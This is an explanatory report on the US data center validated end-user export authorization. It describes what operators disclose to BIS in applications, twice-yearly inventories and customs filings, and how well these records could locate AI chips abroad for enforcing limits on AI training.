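# The US data center validated end-user authorization as a source of data on where AI chips are

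## Chip export licenses and the validated end-user authorization

The data center validated end-user authorization is a standing approval under US export law that lets a data center operator abroad receive AI chips without a separate license for each order. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, created it on 2 October 2024 with the rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). In exchange, operators describe their sites, report their chip inventory twice a year and accept visits by US inspectors. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rewrote the scheme, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

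BIS created the authorization to speed up trade with trusted customers. Although counting chips was never its stated purpose, the paperwork links chips to named sites in foreign countries. How much could a government learn from it about where AI chips are abroad?

People planning for a limit on AI training, or a halt, have the most reason to ask where the chips are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody can enforce such a limit on a building they don't know about, so the plan starts with the hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than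 the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist, and the methods the paper lists include supply chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption and challenge inspections. The duty of a foreign data center to report to BIS is a small example of mandatory reporting that is already law.

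The longer governments wait, the harder chips are to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists hardware becoming too difficult to track among the clearest ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and urges states to identify chip stockpiles at home and abroad. A registry covering most chips would be hard to evade, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), because hiding a large training run by spreading it over many small sites is less efficient and so takes more chips in total. But the same paper notes that an evader could supplement registered chips with older ones that no registry ever recorded.

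### How an ordinary license works

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, give each item on a control list an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers containing them. Codes ending in ".z" cover products that fall under other headings but reach similar performance. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

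The rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. They cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within the same foreign country. A cloud company in Dubai could need permission from BIS to sell its servers to a firm in Riyadh, which would be a reexport, or to another firm in Dubai, which would be an in-country transfer.

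Under BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on applications, as it stood on 27 August 2025, a US supplier seeking a license to sell chips to a data center abroad had to name the purchaser, any intermediary who would handle the goods on the way, the "ultimate consignee" who would receive them, and the end user if that was someone else. Each needed a street address, not a post office box. The supplier also had to enter the ECCN, model number, quantity and price, and describe the intended use in detail, because BIS would reject a description as vague as "research". For AI chips, the supplier also needed a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS would generally limit the licensed quantity to the number on that order.

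BIS may approve the application in whole or in part, deny it, or return it without action. It can also attach conditions to an approval. In a policy on sales of some AI chips to China, BIS (2026) looked for adequate security procedures at the recipient and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

One license can cover several shipments, because BIS lets an applicant apply for a reasonable estimate of everything it will ship while the license is valid. Exports by another supplier, to another recipient or beyond the licensed quantity require another application.

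The license file records where the applicant expected the chips to go, which limits its use for locating them. The applicant must report material changes to BIS during the life of the license, even after the chips have shipped, but the standard form does not require anyone to count the installed chips a year later.

### Measuring the chips

US export rules measure chip performance in a unit of their own, total processing performance (TPP):

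TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Chips tend to run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that policy papers often use as a yardstick, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its fastest version (the SXM module):

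989.5 × 16 = 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but the export formula doesn't use those speeds.

King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) gives the ECCN 3A090 threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 for chips designed or marketed for data centers. One H100 has more than three times that TPP. An applicant adds up the TPP of every chip in the order, so 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster describes a November 2026 BIS rule on remote access that sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

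Large sites matter most to a training limit because they can reach it much sooner. Running nonstop at their full 16-bit rate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the proposed treaty's ban, while a thousand would need less than twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips never sustain their peak rate, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. A list of big data centers would therefore be useful even if it omitted every small one.

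### From single licenses to a standing approval

A validated end-user (VEU) authorization is granted to the company receiving the goods. BIS and its partner agencies vet that company once, along with the sites where it will use the goods. Suppliers can then ship the listed items to those sites without applying for a license each time.

BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) introduced the validated end-user (VEU) authorization in June 2007, for China alone. The same rule tightened controls on goods for Chinese military use, while the new authorization was meant to make sales to civilian customers easier. BIS estimated that US exporters could save as much as several million dollars a year by not needing individual licenses. It later extended the authorization to India. By October 2024 the public list held eleven companies, ten in China and one in India,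 most of them semiconductor companies. The list included Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. BIS now calls this older type the General VEU.

BIS imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and extended them to many more countries a year later. King & Spalding notes that this raised the burden on anyone who wanted to build a data center with US technology in those countries. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the BIS press statement announcing the data center authorization, describes a process in which operators meet strict requirements up front instead of obtaining multiple individual licenses. In the rule itself, BIS wrote that adversaries want AI chips and supercomputing capacity for military ends, but that the same chips can do a great deal of good in "highly trusted environments", which the authorization was meant to cultivate.

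Under the October 2024 text, an approved data center could receive chips and any other item on the US control list that needed a license for the destination and was necessary for a data center. The text excluded military "600 series" goods and anything controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

The new authorization restricted the movement of chips more tightly than the old one. A data center VEU could use the chips only at its own facilities in the authorized country. It could move them within that country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needed specific permission from BIS to send them abroad. Every chip that arrived under the authorization could therefore legally be at only a few addresses. BIS would depend on the twice-yearly reports to know which of an operator's approved sites held a given chip.

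### Who could apply

The authorization replaced a license, so it was of use only where BIS required one. The EAR sort countries into groups, and three of them decided the matter in October 2024:

- D:1, countries under national security controls;
- D:4, countries under missile technology controls; and
- D:5, countries under a US arms embargo.

King & Spalding explains that AI chips needed a license for all three country groups, except for countries also in groups A:5 or A:6, which consist mainly of US partners. The rule then excluded group D:5, which had 23 members at the time, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. That left countries that were neither close partners nor under embargo, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam.

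A data center in Germany or Japan would ordinarily have had no reason to apply, because exporting these chips to it did not require a license. The same was true in Malaysia and Singapore until BIS began to require licenses with the rule of November 2026. The authorization therefore could not have given the US government an overview of the chips in allied countries, however many operators joined under the 2024 text.

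Each approval also covered only one country, so an operator approved in the United Arab Emirates would have needed a separate authorization for a site in Saudi Arabia.

### From application to public listing

An operator applies by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. An exporter or reexporter who wants the operator as a customer can also submit the request. The application lists the items by ECCN, gives the address of each site where the operator will use them, and includes a long file on security and customers. The US government may also nominate a candidate, which may decline.

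Under the October 2024 rule, the operator's government must give the Commerce and State Departments assurances that the technology will be safe and secure. According to the press statement, however, the program only "may include" such assurances. If they are mandatory, an operator could meet every technical requirement and still have to wait for its government to provide them.

The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Department of Commerce and including the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, decides on applications. Its members consider the applicant's record on export controls, its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources, its ties to US and foreign companies, and the host country's own export controls. They may want to inspect the site before they vote. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, in its December 2024 version, gives the committee 30 calendar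 days from when all the agencies have the complete application. Time spent waiting for more information doesn't count, so the review can take longer. The committee must vote unanimously to approve an applicant, but it can remove a company from the list by majority vote. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can escalate the matter to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

A successful applicant receives a letter that sets out the permitted items and the conditions. BIS bases the conditions on the risk, and its examples include denying access to people who work for entities or countries of concern and refusing to provide such customers with computing power above a set threshold. BIS also adds the operator to the public VEU list (Supplement No. 7 to Part 748), which contains less information than the letter, and publishes the change in the Federal Register, the US government's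 official journal. An entry gives the company's name, country, eligible items and approved addresses, and some older entries for China include the building number. The list does not give quantities, so an outsider could learn where an approved data center is but not how many chips it holds.

Shipments can then begin once the exporter has obtained the operator's certification about end use and compliance. The exporter must also notify the operator in writing of the items it is sending, identified by ECCN. A notice can cover one shipment or several, and both sides must keep the notices. BIS receives no application for these deliveries and relies on later reports and inspections instead of reviewing each deal in advance.

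BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status at any time. An applicant that is refused can still seek ordinary licenses. The agency seems to have expected modest demand, since its paperwork estimate assumed the rule would result in ten applications.

A clause in the October 2024 text frees the operator from the conditions attached to an item if the United States stops requiring a license for that item in the operator's country, or if a license exception becomes available. BIS may still review the records of earlier shipments. But an operator that no longer needs the authorization to buy chips has little reason to keep it, so new data depends on a license requirement that a later administration can remove.

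## What an operator must disclose about each data center to be approved

BIS collects most of its information about a data center before the first chip arrives, in a file submitted with the application. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what the file must contain. Part A applies to every candidate for validated end-user status, including semiconductor companies in China and India. Part B, which BIS wrote for data centers in October 2024, adds ten entries, mostly about security and customers. The resulting file is a good record of where an operator intends to use AI chips, but it has little information about how many the operator will have.

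### The company and its addresses

An applicant gives its name, any other names it does business under, a contact person and a full street address. It describes its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments or armed forces. Data center applicants must also describe their dealings with anyone on two US blacklists, the Entity List (foreign parties to which BIS restricts exports) and the Military End-User List. In the preamble to the October 2024 rule, BIS also asked about three Treasury Department sanctions lists and the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions, none of which appear in Supplement No. 8.

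Corporate details don't show where chips are, but BIS would need them to add up one company's holdings. An operator could own a data center in Riyadh through a subsidiary and another in Abu Dhabi through a joint venture, each under a different name and with its own approval.

The addresses are the most useful part of the file for finding chips. An applicant with several locations must list all of its physical addresses in the country and, if different, the address of every place where it will use the controlled items. BIS therefore learns about the company's offices and other premises as well as its data centers, which would give inspectors a list of places to start looking for missing chips.

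Many operators install their servers in another company's building alongside other tenants' machines, an arrangement called colocation. Under the older General VEU, a company may use its items at its own facility or at one over which it demonstrates "effective control". BIS's October 2024 provisions for data centers mention only the end user's "own facility", so it is unclear whether a rented hall qualifies. If it does, a street address could lead inspectors to a building where only some of the servers belong to the approved company.

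BIS partly addressed the problem in its January 2025 amendment. It explained that the owner of the chips should apply, and that any other company operating them needed an authorization too. An owner that could not vouch for everything at the site had to tell BIS which other companies were involved.

### The chips an applicant wants

For each item, the applicant gives the ECCN down to the subparagraph, the technical specifications (including performance), and the intended use. If BIS has already classified the product, the applicant can give the classification's reference number instead. Under Part B, the applicant also describes the controlled items "required in the data center" and explains why they are needed. These may include controlled networking or encryption equipment as well as AI chips.

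BIS can work out the TPP of one chip from these entries, but not the TPP of the whole site, which also depends on the number of chips. An operator's entry in the item list for Nvidia H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, could be identical whether it plans to install 500 of them (about 7.9 million TPP) or 50,000 (about 792 million).

### How much compute each use needs

An operator comes closest to disclosing a quantity in its information security plan. One of the plan's six parts is a "technology control plan", which explains how the company keeps controlled technology from the wrong users. BIS wants this part to describe "how much compute is required for the various end uses involved". A cloud company might give separate figures for the capacity it uses for medical research, language models and ordinary business software.

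BIS does not prescribe a unit for stating computing needs, and the operator's choice greatly affects any estimate of its chip count. An operator that says it needs a million H100-hours a year for medical research could get them from about 114 H100s running nonstop all year, or from about 1,370 running nonstop for a month. A need stated as 100 million TPP could mean about 6,300 H100s, or more than 20,000 chips that only just reach the export control threshold of 4,800 TPP.

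If the operator gives a figure in TPP and lists a single model of chip, BIS could reasonably estimate how many chips the operator plans to use. But this depends on how the operator writes its plan. The figure is also a forecast of demand, and the operator may buy more or fewer chips than it needs.

### What BIS does not ask for

Supplement No. 8 does not request the number of chips, a delivery schedule, a floor plan or the site's power capacity. An applicant might include any of these in its rationale or security plan, but it could complete every entry without them.

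The missing chip count is the most surprising of the four, because BIS asks for the quantity in an ordinary license application. In the October 2024 rule itself, BIS also requires companies that reexport items to a validated end-user to report the quantity and value afterwards. BIS may have left the count out of the application because a standing approval is supposed to cover purchases that the operator has not yet planned. A number would soon be out of date, or would start to work as a cap.

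BIS has no delivery schedule because the supplier and operator agree between themselves when the supplier will give notice of a shipment. BIS therefore can't compare what arrived in a given month with what the operator expected to arrive.

A floor plan would help inspectors more than analysts. Officials who visit a large campus with only a street address depend on the operator to show them the right halls, and they have no earlier drawing they can use to check that they have seen every hall.

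Power capacity would be a useful check on any chip count because it limits how many chips a data center can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a 10-megawatt supply could not run more than about 14,000 of them at full load, even if cooling and the rest of the servers used no power. An operator would also struggle to maintain a false capacity figure, since the local utility knows how much electricity it delivers. Scher and colleagues included power monitoring among their methods for finding existing chips, but an analyst with only the VEU application would have no declared capacity to compare with the readings.

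BIS reserves the right to request additional information while it evaluates an applicant, so it could fill all four of these gaps case by case. But if it asks different operators different questions, their files will be hard to combine. Outsiders also have no way of knowing what it asked.

### Security, staff and networks

The operator must describe the physical security (guards, cameras and locks) and logical security (software controls on who can log in) at each location that will house controlled items. This is the only entry in Part B that BIS expressly asks operators to answer location by location. The answers give BIS some idea of how hard it would be to remove a rack of servers unnoticed, and of what records inspectors might find if someone did, but they don't reveal how many chips are in the building.

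The entries on staff are less helpful because they have little to do with finding or counting chips. BIS asks for a personnel security plan and the policies on which employees may enter the data center or log in to its systems. These are sensible protections against theft and espionage.

The rest of the information security plan covers cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, and incident handling. Cloud providers also describe how their systems are set up and how they verify tenants' identities. In the preamble, BIS expected the cybersecurity plan to include compliance with relevant standards from NIST, the US standards agency, although Supplement No. 8 does not mention them. If the logs record which processors ran which jobs, inspectors could later compare them with a declared inventory. At the application stage, however, BIS receives only the plan for keeping logs.

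BIS also asks for an explanation of the network infrastructure and architecture. A detailed answer could give some indication of a site's size, because chips that train a model together need fast connections, and the network equipment limits how many chips an operator can connect. It could also show whether several buildings work as one data center. This has mattered more since BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to "linked data centers" taken together, meaning facilities that share resources and balance their workloads over a network. An operator must also name its service providers, so BIS can question those companies about a site.

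The last technical entry, in its October 2024 wording, says the applicant must have a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the data center. BIS presumably wrote this to prevent espionage and sabotage, but it also makes a count of the site's chips more useful. If the operator follows the plan, the site will contain no Chinese AI chips, so a full count of the US-controlled chips there would cover nearly all of its capacity for training AI.

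Together, these disclosures make a large file. BIS nevertheless counted the paperwork under its existing system for license applications, with an estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission. Nobody could write a data center's security plan in that time, so the figure is a poor guide to how much work the disclosures take.

### Customers

Under the October 2024 wording, every data center applicant must list its current and potential customers. BIS allows an exception for a "legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances", which might apply where local law protects clients' identities.

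The customer list shows who may use the chips but not where they are, because the operator does not have to say which sites each customer uses or how much each one rents. The list still matters for limiting AI training, since a developer can rent chips without owning any. A complete chip registry that left out customers would show a cloud company's data center but not the developer training a model there.

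### What the January 2025 amendment changed

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, gives the text as amended by the AI Diffusion Rule, which split the data center authorization in two. A "universal" authorization would let a company based in the United States or one of a group of close partner countries build data centers in much of the world. A "national" authorization would cover one country and be open to a wider range of companies.

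| Subject | October 2024 wording | January 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Every data center applicant lists current and potential customers | Only applicants for a national authorization list them |
| Government and military ties (Part B) | Ties to any government or military organization | Ties to those of Macau or a country in group D:5 |
| Chinese equipment | A plan to keep out all Chinese-made equipment and vendors | A plan to limit specified kinds of equipment |

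The most important change is to the customer list. Large US cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, could have applied for universal status without naming their customers. They would still have had to describe how much compute each end use needed, so BIS could have learned that a site in the Gulf was for training language models, but not whose models they were.

The narrower question about government and military ties made less difference than it appears to from the table, because Part A still asked every applicant about its relationships with government and military organizations in any country.

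The amendment also required applicants for a national authorization to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. It did not add a chip count, delivery schedule, floor plan or power rating to the application.

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted operators from disclosing customer lists, but this offered little protection because BIS could have requested the list as additional information. The exemption stayed in the published regulation after BIS disavowed it, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule. The new rule requires data centers to investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls them.

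### Keeping the file up to date

BIS treats the information in an application as "continuing representations", so the applicant remains responsible for its accuracy after submitting it. Under the October 2024 rule, the applicant must promptly report any material or substantive change relating to the authorization, both during review and after approval. BIS does not define "material" or set a deadline in days.

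An operator would clearly have to report a new data center, and it has a strong reason to do so, since suppliers can't use the authorization to ship chips to an address that BIS has not approved. Closing a data center also makes the file inaccurate, but the operator gains nothing by reporting the closure, so BIS may find out late.

The application contains no chip count, so an operator could expand an existing site from 1,000 H100s to 10,000 without making any statement in the application untrue. If the operator gave figures in its plan for how much compute each use needs, it might have to revise the plan. Otherwise, BIS may first learn of the expansion from the operator's next twice-yearly report.

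The January 2025 amendment would have required a company with universal status to notify BIS of each new data center, including its physical address, 180 days before any chips went there. Such advance notice is more useful to people planning for limits on training than a report after the fact.

### Conditions in the approval letter

BIS can impose further duties in the letter that grants the authorization. Besides the limits on customers and users from countries of concern, examples in the October 2024 rule include a commitment to carry out security measures, a ban on access for anyone working for a party on the Entity List, and inspections by US officials. BIS can use such conditions to bind the operator to the guards and login controls described in its application.

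If an operator must limit the computing power that certain customers use, it would have to measure and record their use to stay below the threshold. Those records would also interest an inspector.

None of the examples caps the number of chips or requires counting them. But they are only examples, and BIS tailors the conditions to the risks of each case. It could use a letter to demand serial numbers, a floor plan or notice of every delivery. BIS also intended to specify in each authorization what the operator's regular reports must contain. Adding conditions to the letter may be the easiest way to start getting better data on chip locations, because BIS could ask for more from a new applicant without rewriting the regulation.

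### What the public can see

Very little of this information is public. An entry on the VEU list shows only the company's name, country, eligible items and addresses, the type of authorization, and the Federal Register citations. The customer list, security plans, network description and compute estimates remain with BIS and the other departments that review the application.

Outsiders can still learn from the older entries. The entry for the US chip designer AMD in China cites five notices published between 2010 and 2023, which a researcher could use to trace changes to the entry. The entry for Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, uses asterisks to match items to addresses. For example, its Shanghai headquarters may receive one category of technology, while its depots may receive machines. A data center entry in the same style could show which of an operator's sites may receive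 AI chips.

Other entries are much less specific. Samsung's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, except one class of advanced equipment, that its Xi'an plant needs to develop or produce a certain type of memory chip. If BIS described a data center's eligible items that broadly, the public would not even learn which type of AI chip the site could receive.

The January 2025 amendment would have let data center operators choose a corporate address for the public list instead of the physical one. BIS would still have known where the data center was, but the public might have seen only a head office address.

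## What the twice-yearly reports say about chips on site

Once BIS has approved a data center, the operator must report to BIS twice a year and include an inventory. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the text of section 748.15 of the EAR as of 1 November 2024, requires this in paragraph (f)(1). Companies that ship chips to the operator from a third country must also report. Suppliers that ship directly from the United States don't have to, but their customs filings record the shipments.

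BIS would need all three kinds of record to work out how many chips are at a site. Together, the records cover deliveries fairly well but contain much less about what happens to chips after they arrive.

### What the operator reports

The operator's report has four parts:

- "a record of current inventory of eligible items received";
- the dates when it received the items, "and by whom";
- a description of how it is using its current compute; and
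- a list of its current customers, with a description of their use.

The inventory matters most for locating chips, but its wording is ambiguous. "Current inventory" suggests the stock on hand, while "items received" could mean a running total of deliveries. The two numbers differ once the operator gets rid of any items. BIS also doesn't set a date for the count, so an operator that files on 15 July could count its chips that morning or use its recorded figure for 30 June, the last day of the reporting period.

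Eligible items include more than AI chips, so an inventory could mix AI servers with network switches and encryption equipment. The simplest way to separate them would be by ECCN, but BIS does not ask the operator to give the ECCN of each item.

The operator must give the dates of its deliveries but not the quantity that came on each date. "By whom" is also vague, since it could mean the company, one of its subsidiaries, or the employee who signed for the delivery. If operators name the receiving site, this entry will tie each delivery to a building.

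BIS doesn't specify a unit for describing compute use. "Cloud services and model training" might be enough, or the operator might supply a table of chip-hours. A table would be far more useful because chip-hours imply a minimum number of chips. A thousand chips running nonstop from July to December provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, so an operator that reported a thousand chips and 6 million chip-hours would have at least one figure wrong.

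The customer list may omit customers who leave before the report is due. A developer that rents chips from February to May is no longer a "current" customer in July, so an operator could reasonably leave it out, although BIS could argue that the report must cover the whole half-year. The list is also a weak check on compliance with the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule may require a license when customers headquartered in China use more than 12 million TPP, but BIS could not compare a customer's use with that threshold unless the operator chose to describe that use in chips or TPP.

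BIS introduces all four parts with the words "including, as appropriate". This probably means that an operator may skip a part that doesn't apply to it, such as the customer list if it uses every chip itself. But BIS does not say who decides what is appropriate. The answer is probably in each operator's approval letter, since BIS intended to specify the contents of the reports in each authorization. BIS might therefore require a list of serial numbers from one operator and only a single total from another.

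The regulation has no standard form for the report. It gives a postal address in Washington and the words to write on the package. BIS expected only about ten applications. Its staff could read that many operators' reports, but they would have trouble adding up the inventories if each company laid them out differently.

### Deadlines and delay

The report on January through June is due on 15 July, and the report on July through December is due on 15 January. BIS should hear about a chip that arrives on 30 June within 15 days. If a chip arrives on 1 July, the operator may not report it until 15 January, 198 days later. For an operator that receives chips at a steady pace, the average wait is about 106 days.

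A thousand H100s running at a third of their peak rate would take about five weeks to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. An operator could finish five training runs of that size in the 198 days before it had to report the chips.

The stock figures can also be out of date. On 14 January, the latest figure BIS is sure to have may describe the operator's holdings on the previous 30 June, so it would still include chips that left in July.

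BIS's two reporting periods also overlap by a day, since the second runs "from June 30 to December 31". An operator could list a 30 June delivery in both reports, and an analyst who added up the arrivals would count it twice.

The reporting duty applies to operators "who make use of" the authorization. A company that filled its data center with chips in 2025 and has received none since might argue that it no longer does. BIS could reply that the company still uses the chips. The regulation does not settle this, although a site that has stopped buying chips is just as relevant to a limit on training as one that is still buying them.

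### Chips shipped from another foreign country

If a contractor assembles AI servers in Mexico and ships them straight to Abu Dhabi, the shipment is a reexport. The contractor must report it to BIS by the same two dates, giving:

- the name and address of the validated end-user;
- the eligible destination;
- the quantity;
- the value; and
- the ECCN.

BIS asks only reexporters for a "quantity," and the value of the items helps show what is being counted. If a reexporter reports 28 items worth $84 million, the items average $3 million each, so they must be whole racks of servers, not single chips.

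The EAR uses "eligible destination" in two ways. In the paragraph on where companies may use the authorization, it means a country, but the column with that heading on the public VEU list contains street addresses. A reexporter that gives a street address as the destination would tell BIS which building each shipment went to. If it wrote "United Arab Emirates" instead, its report would still contain the operator's address, but that could be a head office.

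The preamble and the regulation also differ on intermediaries. In the preamble to the October 2024 rule, BIS wrote that reexporters must list any intermediate consignees, the agents abroad who take possession of goods to deliver them. The regulation doesn't include this requirement. Companies have to follow the regulation, so a reexporter could omit a forwarder that stored the servers in its warehouse for a month. That omission is unfortunate because a warehouse along the way is an obvious place for chips to go missing.

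### Chips shipped from the United States

Direct exporters once had to file a similar report. BIS's *Revisions and Technical Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations* (2008) dropped the requirement because BIS already collected the same information by other means. BIS did not name those means, but customs filings are the likely source. Exporters must still file a separate report with BIS on VEU shipments of certain listed items.

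The regulation tells reexporters to report on each end user to whom "the exporter or reexporter" sent items. The quoted phrase looks like a leftover from older wording, since only reexporters have to report and the same phrase appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The law firm Nixon Peabody marked it with "[sic]" in its October 2024 summary, *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization*.

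Exporters file customs data through the government's Automated Export System. The Census Bureau uses the data for trade statistics, and BIS uses it to enforce export controls. Under the February 2025 text of BIS's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)*, exporters must file for all physical goods they ship under a VEU authorization. A false statement in a filing may violate the EAR.

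According to eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, the online text of the regulation as of August 2026, a filing includes the exporter, the scheduled departure date, the carrier, the destination country, and the description, quantity and value of the goods. It also names the "ultimate consignee", the person abroad who receives the shipment, and any intermediate consignee. BIS therefore learns about a forwarder's warehouse when the chips come from the United States, but not necessarily when they come from Mexico.

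These filings usually reach the government before the chips leave. Some exporters have permission to file up to five days after departure, but eCFR's *Automated Export System (AES)* (August 2026 version) lets BIS refuse that permission because the exports use a VEU authorization. If a US supplier's chips reach a data center on 1 July, BIS can already have a record of the shipment. The 198-day delay is more serious for reexports, because the reexporter and the operator have the same deadline and BIS may not receive a report from either until January.

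A filing describes the shipment as the exporter understood it at the time. The consignee's address may not be where the chips will run. The country can also be wrong. According to eCFR, exporters should take special care before naming the United Arab Emirates, Singapore or one of six other places as the final destination, because traders often send US goods onward from there.

Quantities are in the units of the US tariff schedule, so a server with eight chips could count as one item. Exporters must give the ECCN, and for products with a ".z" classification they must put ".z" at the start of the description. This lets BIS identify those products, but it must still know the model to work out how many chips each one contains.

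The AI Diffusion Rule would have made these shipments easier to find. *New BIS License Types* (2025), a January notice to customs filers, introduced one code for data centers with universal status and another for those with national status. It also listed the countries the system would accept for each code, excluding Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. An analyst could have found every direct shipment to an approved data center by searching for the two codes.

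| | Operator's report | Reexporter's report | Exporter's customs filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "By whom" | Name and address | Name and address |
| Quantity | Inventory, with no set unit | Yes | Yes, in tariff units |
| Value and ECCN | No | Yes | Yes |
| Date of each shipment | Date received | No | Scheduled departure |
| Intermediate consignee | No | In the preamble only | Yes, if there is one |
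| Serial numbers of chips | No | No | No |
| When due | 15 July and 15 January | 15 July and 15 January | Normally before departure |

The government does collect identifying numbers for some other goods. Exporters must report the identification numbers of used cars and the serial numbers of certain firearms that they send abroad temporarily.

### Notices to the operator

BIS's *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012) introduced the written notices that suppliers must send to the operator, to help companies work out which conditions applied to which goods. BIS had first proposed that suppliers send a notice stating the quantity within seven days of each shipment. After two commenters asked for more flexibility, BIS dropped the seven-day deadline, and the final text does not mention quantity.

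Many suppliers would presumably include the quantity anyway, as they would on a packing list. But the notice goes to the operator, so BIS would see it only by inspecting the records.

### A worked example

Imagine an operator with two approved sites in the same country, A and B. It buys racks that contain 72 AI chips each. Ten racks of the same model are already at site A, where they arrived under an ordinary license. In the second half of the year:

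- 56 racks arrive at site A from the United States on 1 July;
- 28 racks arrive at site B from Mexico on 10 September;
- the operator moves four of the new racks from A to B in October; and
- it scraps one of the new racks at site A in November.

| | Site A | Site B | Total racks | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New racks delivered | 56 | 28 | 84 | 6,048 |
| Moved in October | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
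| Scrapped in November | −1 | 0 | −1 | −72 |
| New racks at year's end | 51 | 32 | 83 | 5,976 |
| Older racks | 10 | 0 | 10 | 720 |
| All racks at year's end | 61 | 32 | 93 | 6,696 |

The US exporter files customs data on the 56 racks, normally before they leave. The company in Mexico reports its 28 racks to BIS by 15 January. The operator must report its inventory, the two delivery dates, its use of compute and its customers by the same date. Neither the October move nor the November scrapping has its own entry. The operator would have to report them separately only if they counted as a "material or substantive change" to its authorization, which seems unlikely for a few racks.

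BIS asks for an inventory of "items", and a rack, a server and a chip can each be an item. If a rack contains 18 servers with four chips each, the operator could describe the same equipment as 83 racks, 1,494 servers or 5,976 chips. A reader could work out the number of chips from any of these counts if the report named the model. If the report listed only "83" under "AI equipment", the reader could not tell whether that meant racks, servers or chips.

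The operator could report one total for both sites, since the regulation does not require a count at each address. The authorization lets the operator move racks between its own approved sites without further permission, and BIS would have no record of the move. Supplier records would still show 56 racks at A and 28 at B after a move.

If an operator scraps one of 84 new racks, it would report 83 if it counts its stock on hand and 84 if it adds up its deliveries. The regulation does not require the operator to explain the difference. If the operator keeps the broken rack in a storeroom, the chips are still on site and some may still work. Handing the rack to a recycler would be an in-country transfer to another company, which the authorization does not allow. The operator would need separate permission, and BIS might then have a record of the disposal in another file.

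The older racks are the same model as the new ones, so they are arguably "eligible items received". But they came under an ordinary license, so an operator could just as reasonably leave them out. BIS dealt with a similar question in 2012, when a commenter said that some companies stored identical parts together regardless of how they had obtained them. BIS replied that companies had to track what they received under a VEU authorization but did not have to tell identical items apart, and that they could use standard accounting methods to track the totals.

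One of those methods, first-in, first-out, assumes that the oldest items leave first. Under it, the operator's books would show that it had scrapped one of the ten older racks when it had actually scrapped a new one. The operator would report 84 new racks and nine older ones. The total of 93 would be right, but the number under each authorization would be wrong.

An honest operator could therefore report 83, 84, 93 or 94 racks, depending on how it reads the regulation. It would get 94 by adding up every delivery, old and new. The highest and lowest figures differ by 11 racks, or 792 chips, which would be serious under a treaty with the 16-H100 limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

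The BIS regulation does not require operators to report serial numbers, so BIS could not tell whether the 83 racks in January's report were the same ones that arrived in July and September, or whether the operator had sold some and bought replacements elsewhere. Chip-level identifiers would help BIS check.

### The stock equation

Accountants and warehouse managers check a stock of goods with a simple equation:

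closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − removals

For the new racks in the example, this is 0 + 84 − 1 = 83.

The operator's inventory gives the closing stock if it counts the chips on hand. The opening stock comes from the previous report. For the first report, the opening stock is zero if the operator counts only chips that arrived under the authorization. If the operator also counts older chips, BIS has no opening figure, because the application did not require a count. Figures for arrivals come mostly from the reexporters' reports and the customs filings, which include quantities, and the operator's delivery dates help to match them up. A shipment that leaves the United States in late June and arrives in early July will appear in one half-year in the export records and the next in the operator's.

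No one has to report removals, so BIS must calculate them. Suppose that 20 more racks arrive in the next half-year and the operator then reports 101:

83 + 20 − 101 = 2 racks removed

BIS would know that two racks were missing from the count and could ask why. The operator might have scrapped them, sold them illegally or made a mistake. But if it had sold them and still reported 103 racks, the calculation would give zero removals and BIS would see nothing wrong.

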